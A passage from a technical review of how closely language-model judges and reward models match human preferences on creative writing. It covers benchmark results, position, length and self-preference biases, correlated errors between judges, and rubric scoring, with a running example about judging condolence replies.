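The other two generative models score between 50% and 63%, and in English the best of the scoring models matches the better of the two. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English average and the same English scores in seven of the eight genres. That is hardly possible for two unrelated models, so one row is probably a copying error. Dropping one of the two rows raises the 52.7% only to 53.5%. The error would matter more for the claim that larger models judge no better, since the wrong row may belong to the largest scoring model. Nvidia built AceMath to score mathematics, so it was an odd choice for a test of creative writing.

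Ying and colleagues describe the averages as indistinguishable from guessing, but that isn't true of every judge. Random guessing would almost never score 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, and the prompted judges ranged from 42.0% for OpenAI's o3 in Chinese to 68.7% for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro in English. They also stress how much a judge's accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every score is a multiple of one eleventh. There were presumably 11 pairs of poems, so the extremes are 2 and 9 right answers out of 11.

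The texts also differ in length more than the abstract suggests when it calls them length-matched. In English, the chosen responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with standard deviations of 1,802 and 593. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a minority of very long chosen responses accounts for much of the difference in averages. Ying and colleagues take the wider spread among chosen responses as a sign that good writing varies widely in length while mediocre writing follows a formula. They may be right, but a judge could still use length to guess the chosen response in some pairs.

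Reward models that output scores reach about 95% on RewardBench, where many rejected answers contain errors or are unsafe. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect objective faults. This reasonably explains part of the drop in accuracy, but noisy labels would also lower accuracy, and Ying and colleagues don't report how often a new annotator would pick the chosen response. The annotators had also studied detailed standards for each genre, such as whether a script includes stage directions, while the prompted judges received only a general instruction about creativity, style and emotional resonance. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from not having the annotators' criteria.

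### Training on the same kind of label

Judges did better on LitBench, whose labels come from Reddit votes. Earlier stories have more time to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had more. They also required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the totals to differ by at least 25%. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs.

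The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 73%. Other large models scored around 70%, and small ones mostly between 58% and 66%. After training on the older pairs, a scoring reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%, as did a generative one that wrote only "A" or "B". The filters affected accuracy. A smaller scoring model levelled off at about 65% when Fein and colleagues trained it on a much larger set without the timing rule. Without the length correction, it levelled off at about 70% and usually chose the longer story.

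The 78% measures how well the model predicts Reddit votes on stories people wrote. To test the model on AI stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 online workers to compare the model's top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories. The workers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time.

The 56.4% agreement rate is less bad than it looks, because readers disagree with each other. If they split 65–35 on a typical pair, a judge that always picked the more popular story would score 65%. A judge that picked it with probability a would score .65a + .35(1 − a), which equals .564 when a is about 71%. Still, choosing the best and worst of 64 stories should produce easy pairs, so the result is weak evidence for using the model to steer training.

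In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a judge on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' revisions of them, treating each revision as the better version. They tested the judge on the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines 4,729 judgements from five datasets. Experts labelled four of the datasets, and the fifth, LM Arena, uses crowd votes.

Their best model scored 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for o3, the best prompted judge, and 40.9% for GPT-4o. The 74.3% is a plain average of five very different results:

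| Dataset | Pairs | Judge trained on edits | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human against AI) | 1,120 | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice (long stories) | 144 | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP-test (drafts and edits) | 1,206 | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic (human against human) | 300 | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena (crowd votes) | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% |

Counting every pair equally gives 70.0%. The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror may not reflect taste, because the commercial AI detector Pangram scored 100% there without any training on quality. GPT-4o scored 7.5%, which means it could tell the two kinds of text apart almost as reliably but usually chose the AI text. The trained judge did no better than guessing on the crowd votes.

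Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the judge pick the best of 20 model-edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the judge's pick without knowing which was which. The judge's pick had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers and the judge agreed 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when the judge's scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with the judge about 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore send pairs with close scores to people and use the judge for the rest.

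In a third test, a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,133 sets of one chosen and three rejected stories. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%, and a model they trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75.0%. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the three rejected stories are equally good, a judge that scores the chosen story d higher than the others picks it with probability exp(d) / (exp(d) + 3). A score of 66.3% then corresponds to about 86% when choosing between two stories, and 75.0% corresponds to 90%.

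These high figures partly reflect agreement between models. Four language models ranked most of the stories, and people then checked the winner. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A person who checks a proposed winner may accept a story that they wouldn't have picked on their own. About half of the 100,000 training pairs also had labels from a language model, so the trained judge learned from a similar source. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges did markedly worse when the chosen story was written by a human.

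### Why the same judge scores differently

| Test | Source of labels | Guessing | Best prompted judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (January 2026) | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7%, Doubao-1.5-Pro (2025), English | 81.8%, English |
| LitBench (March 2026) | Reddit votes | 50% | 73%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 78% |
| Writing Quality (2025) | Experts and crowd votes | 50% | 64.3%, o3 (2025) | 74.3% |
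| StoryAlign (2026) | Model votes that people checked, some human rankings | 25% | 66.3%, GPT-4o (2024) | 75.0% |

Judges that do well on one of these tests often fail on another. Fein and colleagues ran their Reddit-trained judge on the five Writing Quality datasets, where it got 2,463 of 4,736 pairs right, or 52%. The judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on edits scored 24.0% on StoryAlign, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4o was the worst of the listed models on Writing Quality but the best existing judge on StoryAlign. Training on labels seems to mostly teach a judge the preferences behind those labels. A judge that predicts Reddit votes on fiction would be a poor choice for the condolence replies, however well it scores on LitBench.

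All the prompted judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and the papers give no scores for models released in the second half of 2026. Newer models may do much better, but among the older ones, general ability did not reliably predict agreement with people. For example, o3 led the prompted judges on Writing Quality but got only 48.1% in English on WritingPreferenceBench. A developer would need to test a current model on the condolence pairs.

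The results also conflict on whether a judge should reason before choosing. Ying and colleagues argue that reasoning explains the success of generative reward models, but the three they tested all reason, and their English scores differ by 25 points. Among their prompted judges, reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative judge to write an explanation first, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The judge learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, so poor explanations may have caused the drop.

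How often a model judge agrees with people depends at least as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the design of the judge. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) took writing requests with several requirements and had a model answer each one in full, then again with one requirement removed, then two, and so on. An answer written with more requirements missing should fit the original request less well, so each pair has an expected order. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from 2024, put about 97% of pairs in that order, and people put about 98%. But a missing requirement is much easier to notice than a lack of originality, and any judge would look good on pairs with such obvious differences.

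### Ranking whole models

Some judges are used to rank models, a task in which individual errors matter less. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) had nine models write jokes for 700 prompts and compared every pair of models on every prompt. Ajayi and Mitra first tried having a judge score each joke separately. When the judge gave four ratings from 1 to 5, which they converted to a 100-point scale, 88.5% of jokes got exactly 70. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of jokes scored between 13 and 16. Asking the judge which of two jokes was funnier worked better, but only after they revised the judge's prompt, because about 62% of the verdicts in an early trial were ties.

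Ajayi and Mitra then fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each model, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On one set of prompts GPT-5 led Kimi K2 by 73 points, so its joke should beat Kimi K2's about 60% of the time. Two judges from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed on 82.9% of individual comparisons and put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order.

Such rankings can be stable even if a judge is often wrong. Suppose people prefer one model's jokes 70% of the time and the judge matches their preference 70% of the time, with independent errors. The judge will then pick that model's joke on .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = 58% of prompts, and over 400 prompts it will almost certainly rank that model first. But if a developer used the judge's individual verdicts as labels, 30% of the labels would be wrong. Two judges can also agree on a ranking because they share a bias,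 so developers still need to check the ranking against people's preferences.

For that check, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes. Their alpha was .416, and it rose to .432 with the Llama judge added as a fourth rater. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This may be true, but it isn't clear that the raters agreed beyond chance, because each vote was recorded as the name of the winning model.

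Alpha's estimate of chance agreement comes from shuffled labels, and shuffled model names seldom match, because different pairs involve different models. But two people tossing coins over the same pair will pick the same winner half the time. If the nine models won equally often, shuffled names would differ 8/9 of the time, and the coin-tossers would get

α = 1 − (1/2) / (8/9) ≈ .44

The exact baseline depends on how often each model won and how often people called a tie, but guessing could easily produce .416. The same coding might explain why the alpha of .412 in Ajayi and Mitra's HumorGen study was too high for the votes it was calculated from.

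Comparing the judge with an average of many people also reduces noise. For *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had nine students rate science fiction stories from 0 to 5 on criteria such as character depth. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the students' average at between .61 and .69. If both sets of scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of r means they agree on the order of a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of story pairs, which here is about 71% to 74%. An average of nine ratings is less noisy than one reader's label, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 73% on LitBench. The stories also came from a single system and mostly had similar scores, which makes them harder to rank.

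### When is a judge as good as another rater?

A judge is as good as another rater, for predicting labels, if it agrees with a person at least as often as a second person from the same group does, on the same pairs. When raters match the majority view 80% of the time with independent errors, two of them agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that agrees with one of them 68% of the time has therefore reached human level, although 68% sounds poor. At 73%, it would match the majority view more often than a rater does:

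a = (.73 − .20) / (.80 − .20) ≈ 88%

For the condolence replies, the developer could have three bereaved people each label the same 400 pairs. The developer then treats each person in turn as the reference and counts how often the other two people match that person's labels and how often the judge does. With 400 pairs, each rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so a judge that scores 2 points below the people might match as often as they do. The people also have to agree with each other clearly more often than chance. If they match on only 52% of pairs, random labels would do about as well as a person's.

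Passing this test with online workers would not show that the judge can replace bereaved readers. Matching one rater also does not make a judge as good as a panel. If three people each match the majority view 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote matches it about 90% of the time. Asking the same judge three times mostly produces the same answer, so agreement stays near 80%. Adding a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

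The pattern of a judge's mistakes also matters once its labels become training data. A judge with 80% accuracy mislabels about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. If 40 people had made those errors for unrelated reasons, many would cancel out in training. But if the judge made most of them by picking responses that follow the usual empathic template, a model trained on the labels would learn to use that template.

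## Which systematic errors do model judges make?

Because a model learns a judge's consistent mistakes, a biased judge is worse for training data than a noisy one. Suppose readers prefer one kind of condolence reply to another by 75 to 25, and a judge reports their preferences but flips 20% of the verdicts at random. Its labels will favour the more popular kind in

.75 × .8 + .25 × .2 = .65

or 65% of pairs. The preference looks weaker than it is, but it still points the right way, and a reward model can learn it from enough pairs.

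Suppose that when two replies are equally warm, the judge picks the one that follows the usual empathic template 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels will learn to give the template a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would learn the same bonus for a quality that readers prefer by 70 to 30. Collecting 10,000 more labels from the same judge would make the estimate of the template's bonus more precise but would not remove it.

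### Near-perfect scores for AI stories

Tutone and colleagues also gave a model judge the 200 short stories on which they had tested the computed measures of creativity. People had written 100 of the stories for r/WritingPrompts, and five models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written 20 each. A group of 115 human raters scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, producing 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, scored the same dimensions one at a time. Neither the raters nor the judge knew who had written a story. The table shows the average scores on six of the dimensions.

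| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two groups of stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions, and on six of them it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

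On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was .31 for elaboration, .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores followed its own elaboration scores most closely and did not correlate with its surprise scores, so it seems to have rated something like detail when asked to rate creativity. The Creativity Index, which measures overlap with web text, did no better than the judge, with a correlation of .07 with people's creativity ratings across all 200 stories.

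These correlations would be low even for a decent judge, because an average of two ratings is noisy and the judge's scores hardly varied. The 100 human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so they lost only ten points in total, and at most ten stories can have lost a full point. Translation is another weakness in the comparison of human and AI stories. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read every story in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones. Anyone who chose the Italian version of a human story read a person's plot in a model's prose, which may have hidden differences that were visible in English.

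The judge wrote none of the stories, so its preference was for AI-style text in general, not for its own writing. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, Llama 3.3, which dates from December 2024. The result may extend to other models of its generation, since GPT-4o usually chose the AI text over the human one in the Writing Quality benchmark. We don't know how strongly a judge from late 2026 would favour AI stories.

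The instructions may have partly caused the ceiling. People rated stories from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and a merely competent story could meet that definition. This would raise all the judge's scores, but it doesn't explain why the human stories scored lower.

A developer can find a ceiling by counting how often the judge gives each score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, set aside two of their ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, because at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores in every dimension. A developer could run the same count on 200 condolence replies, including some that bereaved readers found hollow. If nearly all of them get 4 or 5, the scores are useless for choosing between replies. Asking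 the judge which of two replies is warmer forces it to separate them, as it did with jokes in HumorRank. But a forced choice doesn't help if the judge can't tell which reply is warmer, and it adds the risk that the judge will choose by position.

### Position

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) measured position bias with *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) replayed 4,947 rounds that people had played online, choosing from the same ten cards in each round. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a new random order each time.

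Because the order was random, a judge without position bias should pick each of the ten slots about equally often. A chi-square statistic measures the departure from this:

χ² = Σ (O_p − E_p)² / E_p

Here O_p is the number of times the model picked slot p and E_p is the expected number, about 989. Chance alone would give a value near 9. The models' values ranged from 282 for Gemini to 1,851 for DeepSeek, which favoured the third slot. With nearly 10,000 picks, the test detects even small biases. If DeepSeek's entire bias was towards the third slot, it picked that slot about 23% of the time instead of 10%. Under the same assumption, Gemini picked its most-picked slot about 15% of the time.

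Nobody has fully explained why model judges favour answers in certain positions, but post-training seems to contribute. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as judges of story pairs, using the base model and the model from each stage of post-training. They found that post-training made the stories' order and length influence the models' judgments more.

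The developer can cancel a position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If the judge gives a reply an 80% chance of being warmer when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second, the average is 65%. This doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge returns only a letter instead of a probability, the developer can keep the pairs where it picks the same reply in both orders and send the rest to people. Discarding the rest would remove the close comparisons, just as keeping only unanimous human votes does.

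### Length

A judge can learn to favour length from preference data in which the better answers also tend to be longer. To test for this, the developer can fit a line to the judge's choices. Nik Khah and Bahreini used

P(judge picks x over y) = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

where "surprise" is how hard a language model finds the story to predict, per token. The coefficient c shows how far length moves the judge between stories that are equally predictable. If c were .10, doubling a story's length would raise its chance of winning by .10 × ln 2, or about 7 percentage points. Setting the length term to zero then estimates what the judge would have chosen between texts of equal length.

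As with the story upvotes, this correction can remove real quality. A condolence may be longer because it recalls how the father grumbled through family funerals. A more direct method is a padding test, in which the developer adds a sentence that only repeats what the reply already says and checks whether the judge rates the reply higher. If it does, length itself is influencing the rating.

All these corrections work only if the judge can do the task. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked this by pairing each story with a copy whose words were in random order, and a judge passed if it preferred the real story in at least 80% of the pairs. Every judge passed when asked which response was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed but every trained judge failed. One Zephyr judge preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. The researchers averaged over both orders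 of presentation, so a preference for the first or second position can't explain this. Perhaps the judge associated disorder with creativity. These models have only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one may well pass, but a developer can check by scrambling 60 condolence replies, which takes a minute, and asking the judge which version of each is warmer.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

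Researchers disagree about what causes self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by similar models. The judge may favour text that is easy for it to predict, which its own text usually is. It may recognise its own writing and favour it. Or its writing may be better, in which case the preference isn't a bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that judges' preference for predictable text barely grew as training proceeded, although it should grow if training causes it. Training did make the models' own stories more predictable. Zephyr's trained stories were 24% to 25% less surprising per token than its base model's, and OLMo-2's were 7% to 9% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the models judged which story was better, the best estimates showed that no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage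 point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. It also didn't measure how strongly judges favour text from their own family, because each judge read only the other family's stories.

Two other papers suggest that familiarity is at most part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had judges compare answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −.3 to −.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. The most predictable quarter of outputs still had self-preference scores of 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for medical conversations (a score above 1 indicates self-preference). The programming score rose to 1.88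 when judges recognised the output as their own, so recognition may matter more than familiarity, although neither task is much like writing a condolence.

Chae and colleagues found that what looks like self-preference can be a difference in quality. They had ten models each select 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. The models had not written any prose, so no judge could recognise its own style. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than the others', and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded the two judges with compressed scores, judges favoured their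 own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

They then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection" than under "another language model", and the label affected scores whether or not it was true. Judges' own selections averaged 4.92 under the first label and 4.50 under the second, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

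This is good evidence that developers should hide authorship from the judge. It doesn't show that blind judges have no self-preference when they read prose, because the design removed the style that a judge might recognise. For the condolence replies, the developer could collect pairs that bereaved readers rated as equally warm, with one reply in each pair from the judge's own model family. If the judge picks its own family's reply much more than half the time, the developer should use a judge from another family. Changing families won't remove a preference for AI prose in general, since Llama gave near-perfect scores to stories by models from five other companies. To detect that preference, the test also needs pairs in which readers liked a person's reply at least as much as a model's.

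### When judges agree with each other

Developers often use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works well if the mistakes are independent. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would all agree on 52% of yes-or-no questions, and their unanimous answers would be right in

.8³ / (.8³ + .2³) = .512 / .520 ≈ 98%

of cases. But model judges can have much more in common with each other than with people. In the card game, the models picked the human player's card in only 13% to 18% of rounds, against 10% for guessing, while pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45%. A simple rule that ignored the sentence and picked the card with the best record in other people's games matched the human player 19% of the time. To be fair, that rule drew on more than 84,000 rounds of human choices, whereas the models saw no examples.

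Fettach and colleagues attribute much of the models' agreement to shared preferences for positions and topics. They could predict between 17% and 36% of a model's picks from each card's slot and topics alone, without the sentence it completed. Topics are a convincing explanation, because every model except GPT-5.2 picked jokes about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five picked fewer about politics or identity. Position is less convincing, because the two models in each comparison had seen the cards in different orders. If both favoured the third slot, they would usually have picked different cards.

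The dataset has only one human choice per round, so it can't show how often two people would pick the same card. If two people would match only 20% of the time, the models predicted people's choices almost as well as another person could. The models' agreement with each other would then show that their taste is more uniform than people's, but not that it is especially far from the average person's.

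*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people judge emotion in old books. Three models from 2024 and 2025 and three people judged whether each passage mainly expressed a particular emotion. In a sample of 1,350 passages, the models were unanimous on 85.2% and the people on 62.6%. The majority of the models matched the majority of the people on only 58.1%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. For sarcasm, the models were unanimous on 94% of passages and the people on 25%, the rate expected if all three people had tossed coins.

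Reichman and colleagues argue that 58% is within the range of human disagreement, since people agreed on 63%. But the 63% is how often all three people agreed, which is a harder condition to meet. By the same arithmetic as for the three joke raters, any two of the people agreed on

.626 + .374 / 3 ≈ 75%

of passages on average, so the models were a good deal further from people than people were from each other.

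When all three models agreed, their answer matched the human majority on 65.8% of passages. The researchers take this as evidence that unanimity is a useful signal of confidence. But for this figure and the overall 58.1% both to be right, the model majority must have matched the human majority on only about 14% of the passages where the models were divided. That is so far below chance that the two figures may come from different samples or ways of averaging. Even if 65.8% is correct, it is far below the 98% that independent judges would reach.

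To see how shared mistakes do this, imagine three judges that are each right 80% of the time. On 69% of passages they all give one shared answer, as copies of a single judge would, and on the rest they err independently. They would be unanimous on 85% of passages, like the three models, but their unanimous answers would be right in only

(.69 × .8 + .31 × .512) / (.69 + .31 × .52) ≈ 83%

of cases. The developer would have paid for three judges and learned little more than one could tell them.

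Judges agreed more closely in another comparison. *One Model, Many Modes* used five judges to score 950 responses that a small model had written to 95 prompts. When comparing two responses to the same prompt, two judges preferred opposite ones in only 2.9% to 8.4% of comparisons for quality and 1.5% to 6.1% for novelty. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore seldom reverse a preference, so the verdicts were not just one judge's random choices.

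The scores themselves were less stable. All five judges agreed on the score for fewer than 10% of responses, and the average quality scores of two OpenAI judges differed by 0.71 on a 5-point scale. A rule such as "keep everything that scores at least 4" would produce quite different datasets depending on the judge. Reversals are rare partly because many responses tie on a 5-point scale, and ties don't count as reversals. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI, so they may have similar tendencies, and the researchers warn that agreement between judges shows consistency, not correctness.

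The condolence developer can check whether another judge is worth adding by taking the pairs where the first judge disagrees with bereaved readers and counting how often the new judge makes the same mistake. If both judges are right 80% of the time and err independently, the new judge should repeat about 20% of the first judge's mistakes. If it repeats 70%, its agreement will make most of those mistakes look confirmed.

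### False certainty

A developer who wants soft labels could ask a model judge the same question many times and record the spread of its answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether this spread resembles human disagreement. They took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and asked four models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to label each comment 40 times. For every comment, they measured uncertainty as entropy:

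H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of answers for each emotion. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses sadness and 0.97 if 60% choose sadness and 40% choose caring. The correlation between human and model entropy was only .20 to .24, so a model's hesitation said little about whether people would disagree. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions labels, reached .47, though it may have had an advantage if some of the test comments were also in its training data.

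A likely reason is that repeated answers come from the same model. People disagree because they have different experiences and read the comment differently, whereas sampling a model again mostly shows how consistently it gives the same reading. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, brought the spread somewhat closer to people's on average, but did much less to show which comments people would disagree about.

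The paper's title also slightly overstates how well the models label emotions. They did well on emotions that people tend to name outright. For gratitude, the correlation between the share of people and the share of model answers choosing the emotion was .63 to .76. For approval, which readers often have to infer, it was .10 to .15. The researchers recommend that people check any emotion with a correlation below .3. For "caring", probably the closest of the 28 categories to warmth in a condolence, the correlation was between .19 and .29 for the four models.

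Inoshita and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers afterwards, using some of the human labels. Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. Bias correction subtracts each emotion's average excess, such as the 18 percentage points by which GPT-5.4-mini overused disapproval. Isotonic regression fits a separate curve for each emotion to convert the model's share of answers into an estimated share of people. For example, it might convert 100% for sadness into 60%. The curve never slopes downwards, so a higher share from the model never becomes a lower estimate for people.

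They measured the remaining gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If people split 60–40 between two emotions and the model always chooses the more popular one, the divergence is about 0.24.

| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .558 | .587 | .584 | .453 |
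| Temperature scaling | .546 | .562 | .572 | .449 |
| Bias correction | .505 | .559 | .518 | .487 |
| Isotonic regression | .491 | .518 | .500 | .471 |

Isotonic regression narrowed the gap by 12% to 14% for three of the models but widened it for Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa had a divergence of .299 without correction.

Qwen3-8B's low starting figure overstates its ability, because the model often defaulted to "neutral". It showed a similar tendency on EmoBank, where it rated how pleasant, exciting and controlled each sentence felt. Its average error was the smallest of the four models, but its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale and tracked differences between sentences less closely than GPT-5.4-mini's and Claude Haiku 4.5's did. A developer who chose a judge by average error alone would therefore pick the model that distinguishes least between texts.

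For the condolence replies, a useful test needs a few hundred replies, each rated by several bereaved people. The developer can compare the raters' split on each reply with the spread of the judge's repeated answers, then fit an isotonic curve on half of the replies and test it on the other half. If about 70% of readers usually agree when the judge's score is "100% warm", the curve can correct that score to 70%. It can't separate two replies that the judge always calls warm, even if one comforts nearly everyone and the other, such as "She is with God now", comforts only some readers.

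## Can a rubric or a simulated reader make the quality checkable?

With a rubric, the developer asks several narrow questions instead of one broad question about warmth, then adds up the answers. This can work because a judge that calls nearly every reply warm may still be able to tell whether a reply to someone grieving mentions the person who died.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose the developer writes four criteria for the condolence replies and gives each a weight: names the loss (3), offers specific help (2), contains no stock phrases (2) and is under 120 words (1). A judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). The score is the weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight:

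score = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here are three replies to the daughter whose father grumbled through every family funeral.

| Reply | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm bringing dinner on Thursday, and I can drive you anywhere you need to go this week." | All except naming the loss | (2 + 2 + 1) / 8 = .625 |
| "I'm so sorry for your loss. I keep picturing your dad at his own funeral, complaining about the sandwiches." | Names the loss, under 120 words | (3 + 1) / 8 = .5 |
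| "Your father has died. I can deliver a lasagne on Thursday at six. Please confirm by noon." | All | 8 / 8 = 1 |

The first reply would suit someone with a broken leg just as well. The second has the lowest score, although it is probably the one the daughter would keep, and the third has a perfect score despite being the coldest.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, uses the term "compensation" for cases like the first reply, which makes up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones. The developer can fix this by raising the weight for naming the loss above 4, which puts the second reply ahead of the first. The developer could also give credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them. Neither change affects the third reply, which already meets every criterion. A fifth criterion such as "sounds as if the writer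 cares" would catch it, but that more or less restates the original question about warmth.

A rubric makes parts of the label checkable. A program can count the words and look for listed phrases, and two people who disagree about whether a reply names the loss can point to a line in it. But marking the four criteria correctly doesn't show that their weighted total measures warmth. To test that, the developer still has to ask bereaved readers which reply in each pair is warmer and see whether that reply also gets the higher score.

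The scores also depend on how the formula handles penalties. Suppose the developer turns the third criterion into a penalty, "uses a stock phrase", with a weight of −2. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides by the sum of the positive weights, which is now 6, and sets any negative score to 0. The first reply then scores 3/6 = .5 and the second (3 + 1 − 2)/6 ≈ .33. Their order hasn't changed, but a developer who keeps every reply that scores at least .5 would now discard the second. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding a penalty, which brings the scores back to .625 and .5.

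If the judge gives partial marks, the weights can be misleading too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two criteria with equal weights can add unequal amounts to the score, even when the judge correctly separates replies that meet them from those that don't. For example, a judge might give 0.9 to replies with specific help and 0.1 to replies without it, but 0.6 to replies free of stock phrases and 0.4 to the others. If both criteria have a weight of 2, offering help adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the top of the fraction, while avoiding stock phrases adds only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so in practice it counts for a quarter as much.

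### Fourteen tests for a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to make creativity checkable with a rubric, applied by human judges. The paper adapts 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories from the Torrance tests, a set of psychological tests of creative thinking, and groups them under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. One test is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story avoids clichés. A story's score is the number of tests it passes, so each test has equal weight.

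Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts for each story. Professional writers' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the language models of 2023. When language models applied the tests, none of their verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Those models are now very old, but as with jokes, naming a quality such as an earned ending doesn't enable a judge to recognise it. The experts didn't always agree with one another. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used verdicts on these same 48 stories for their personalised judges, which learned to predict each expert separately.

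### One mark per criterion, or one for the whole list

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models rather than just to test them. A language model turned the reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts into lists of criteria, with an average of 7.5 criteria per list. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A small model then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

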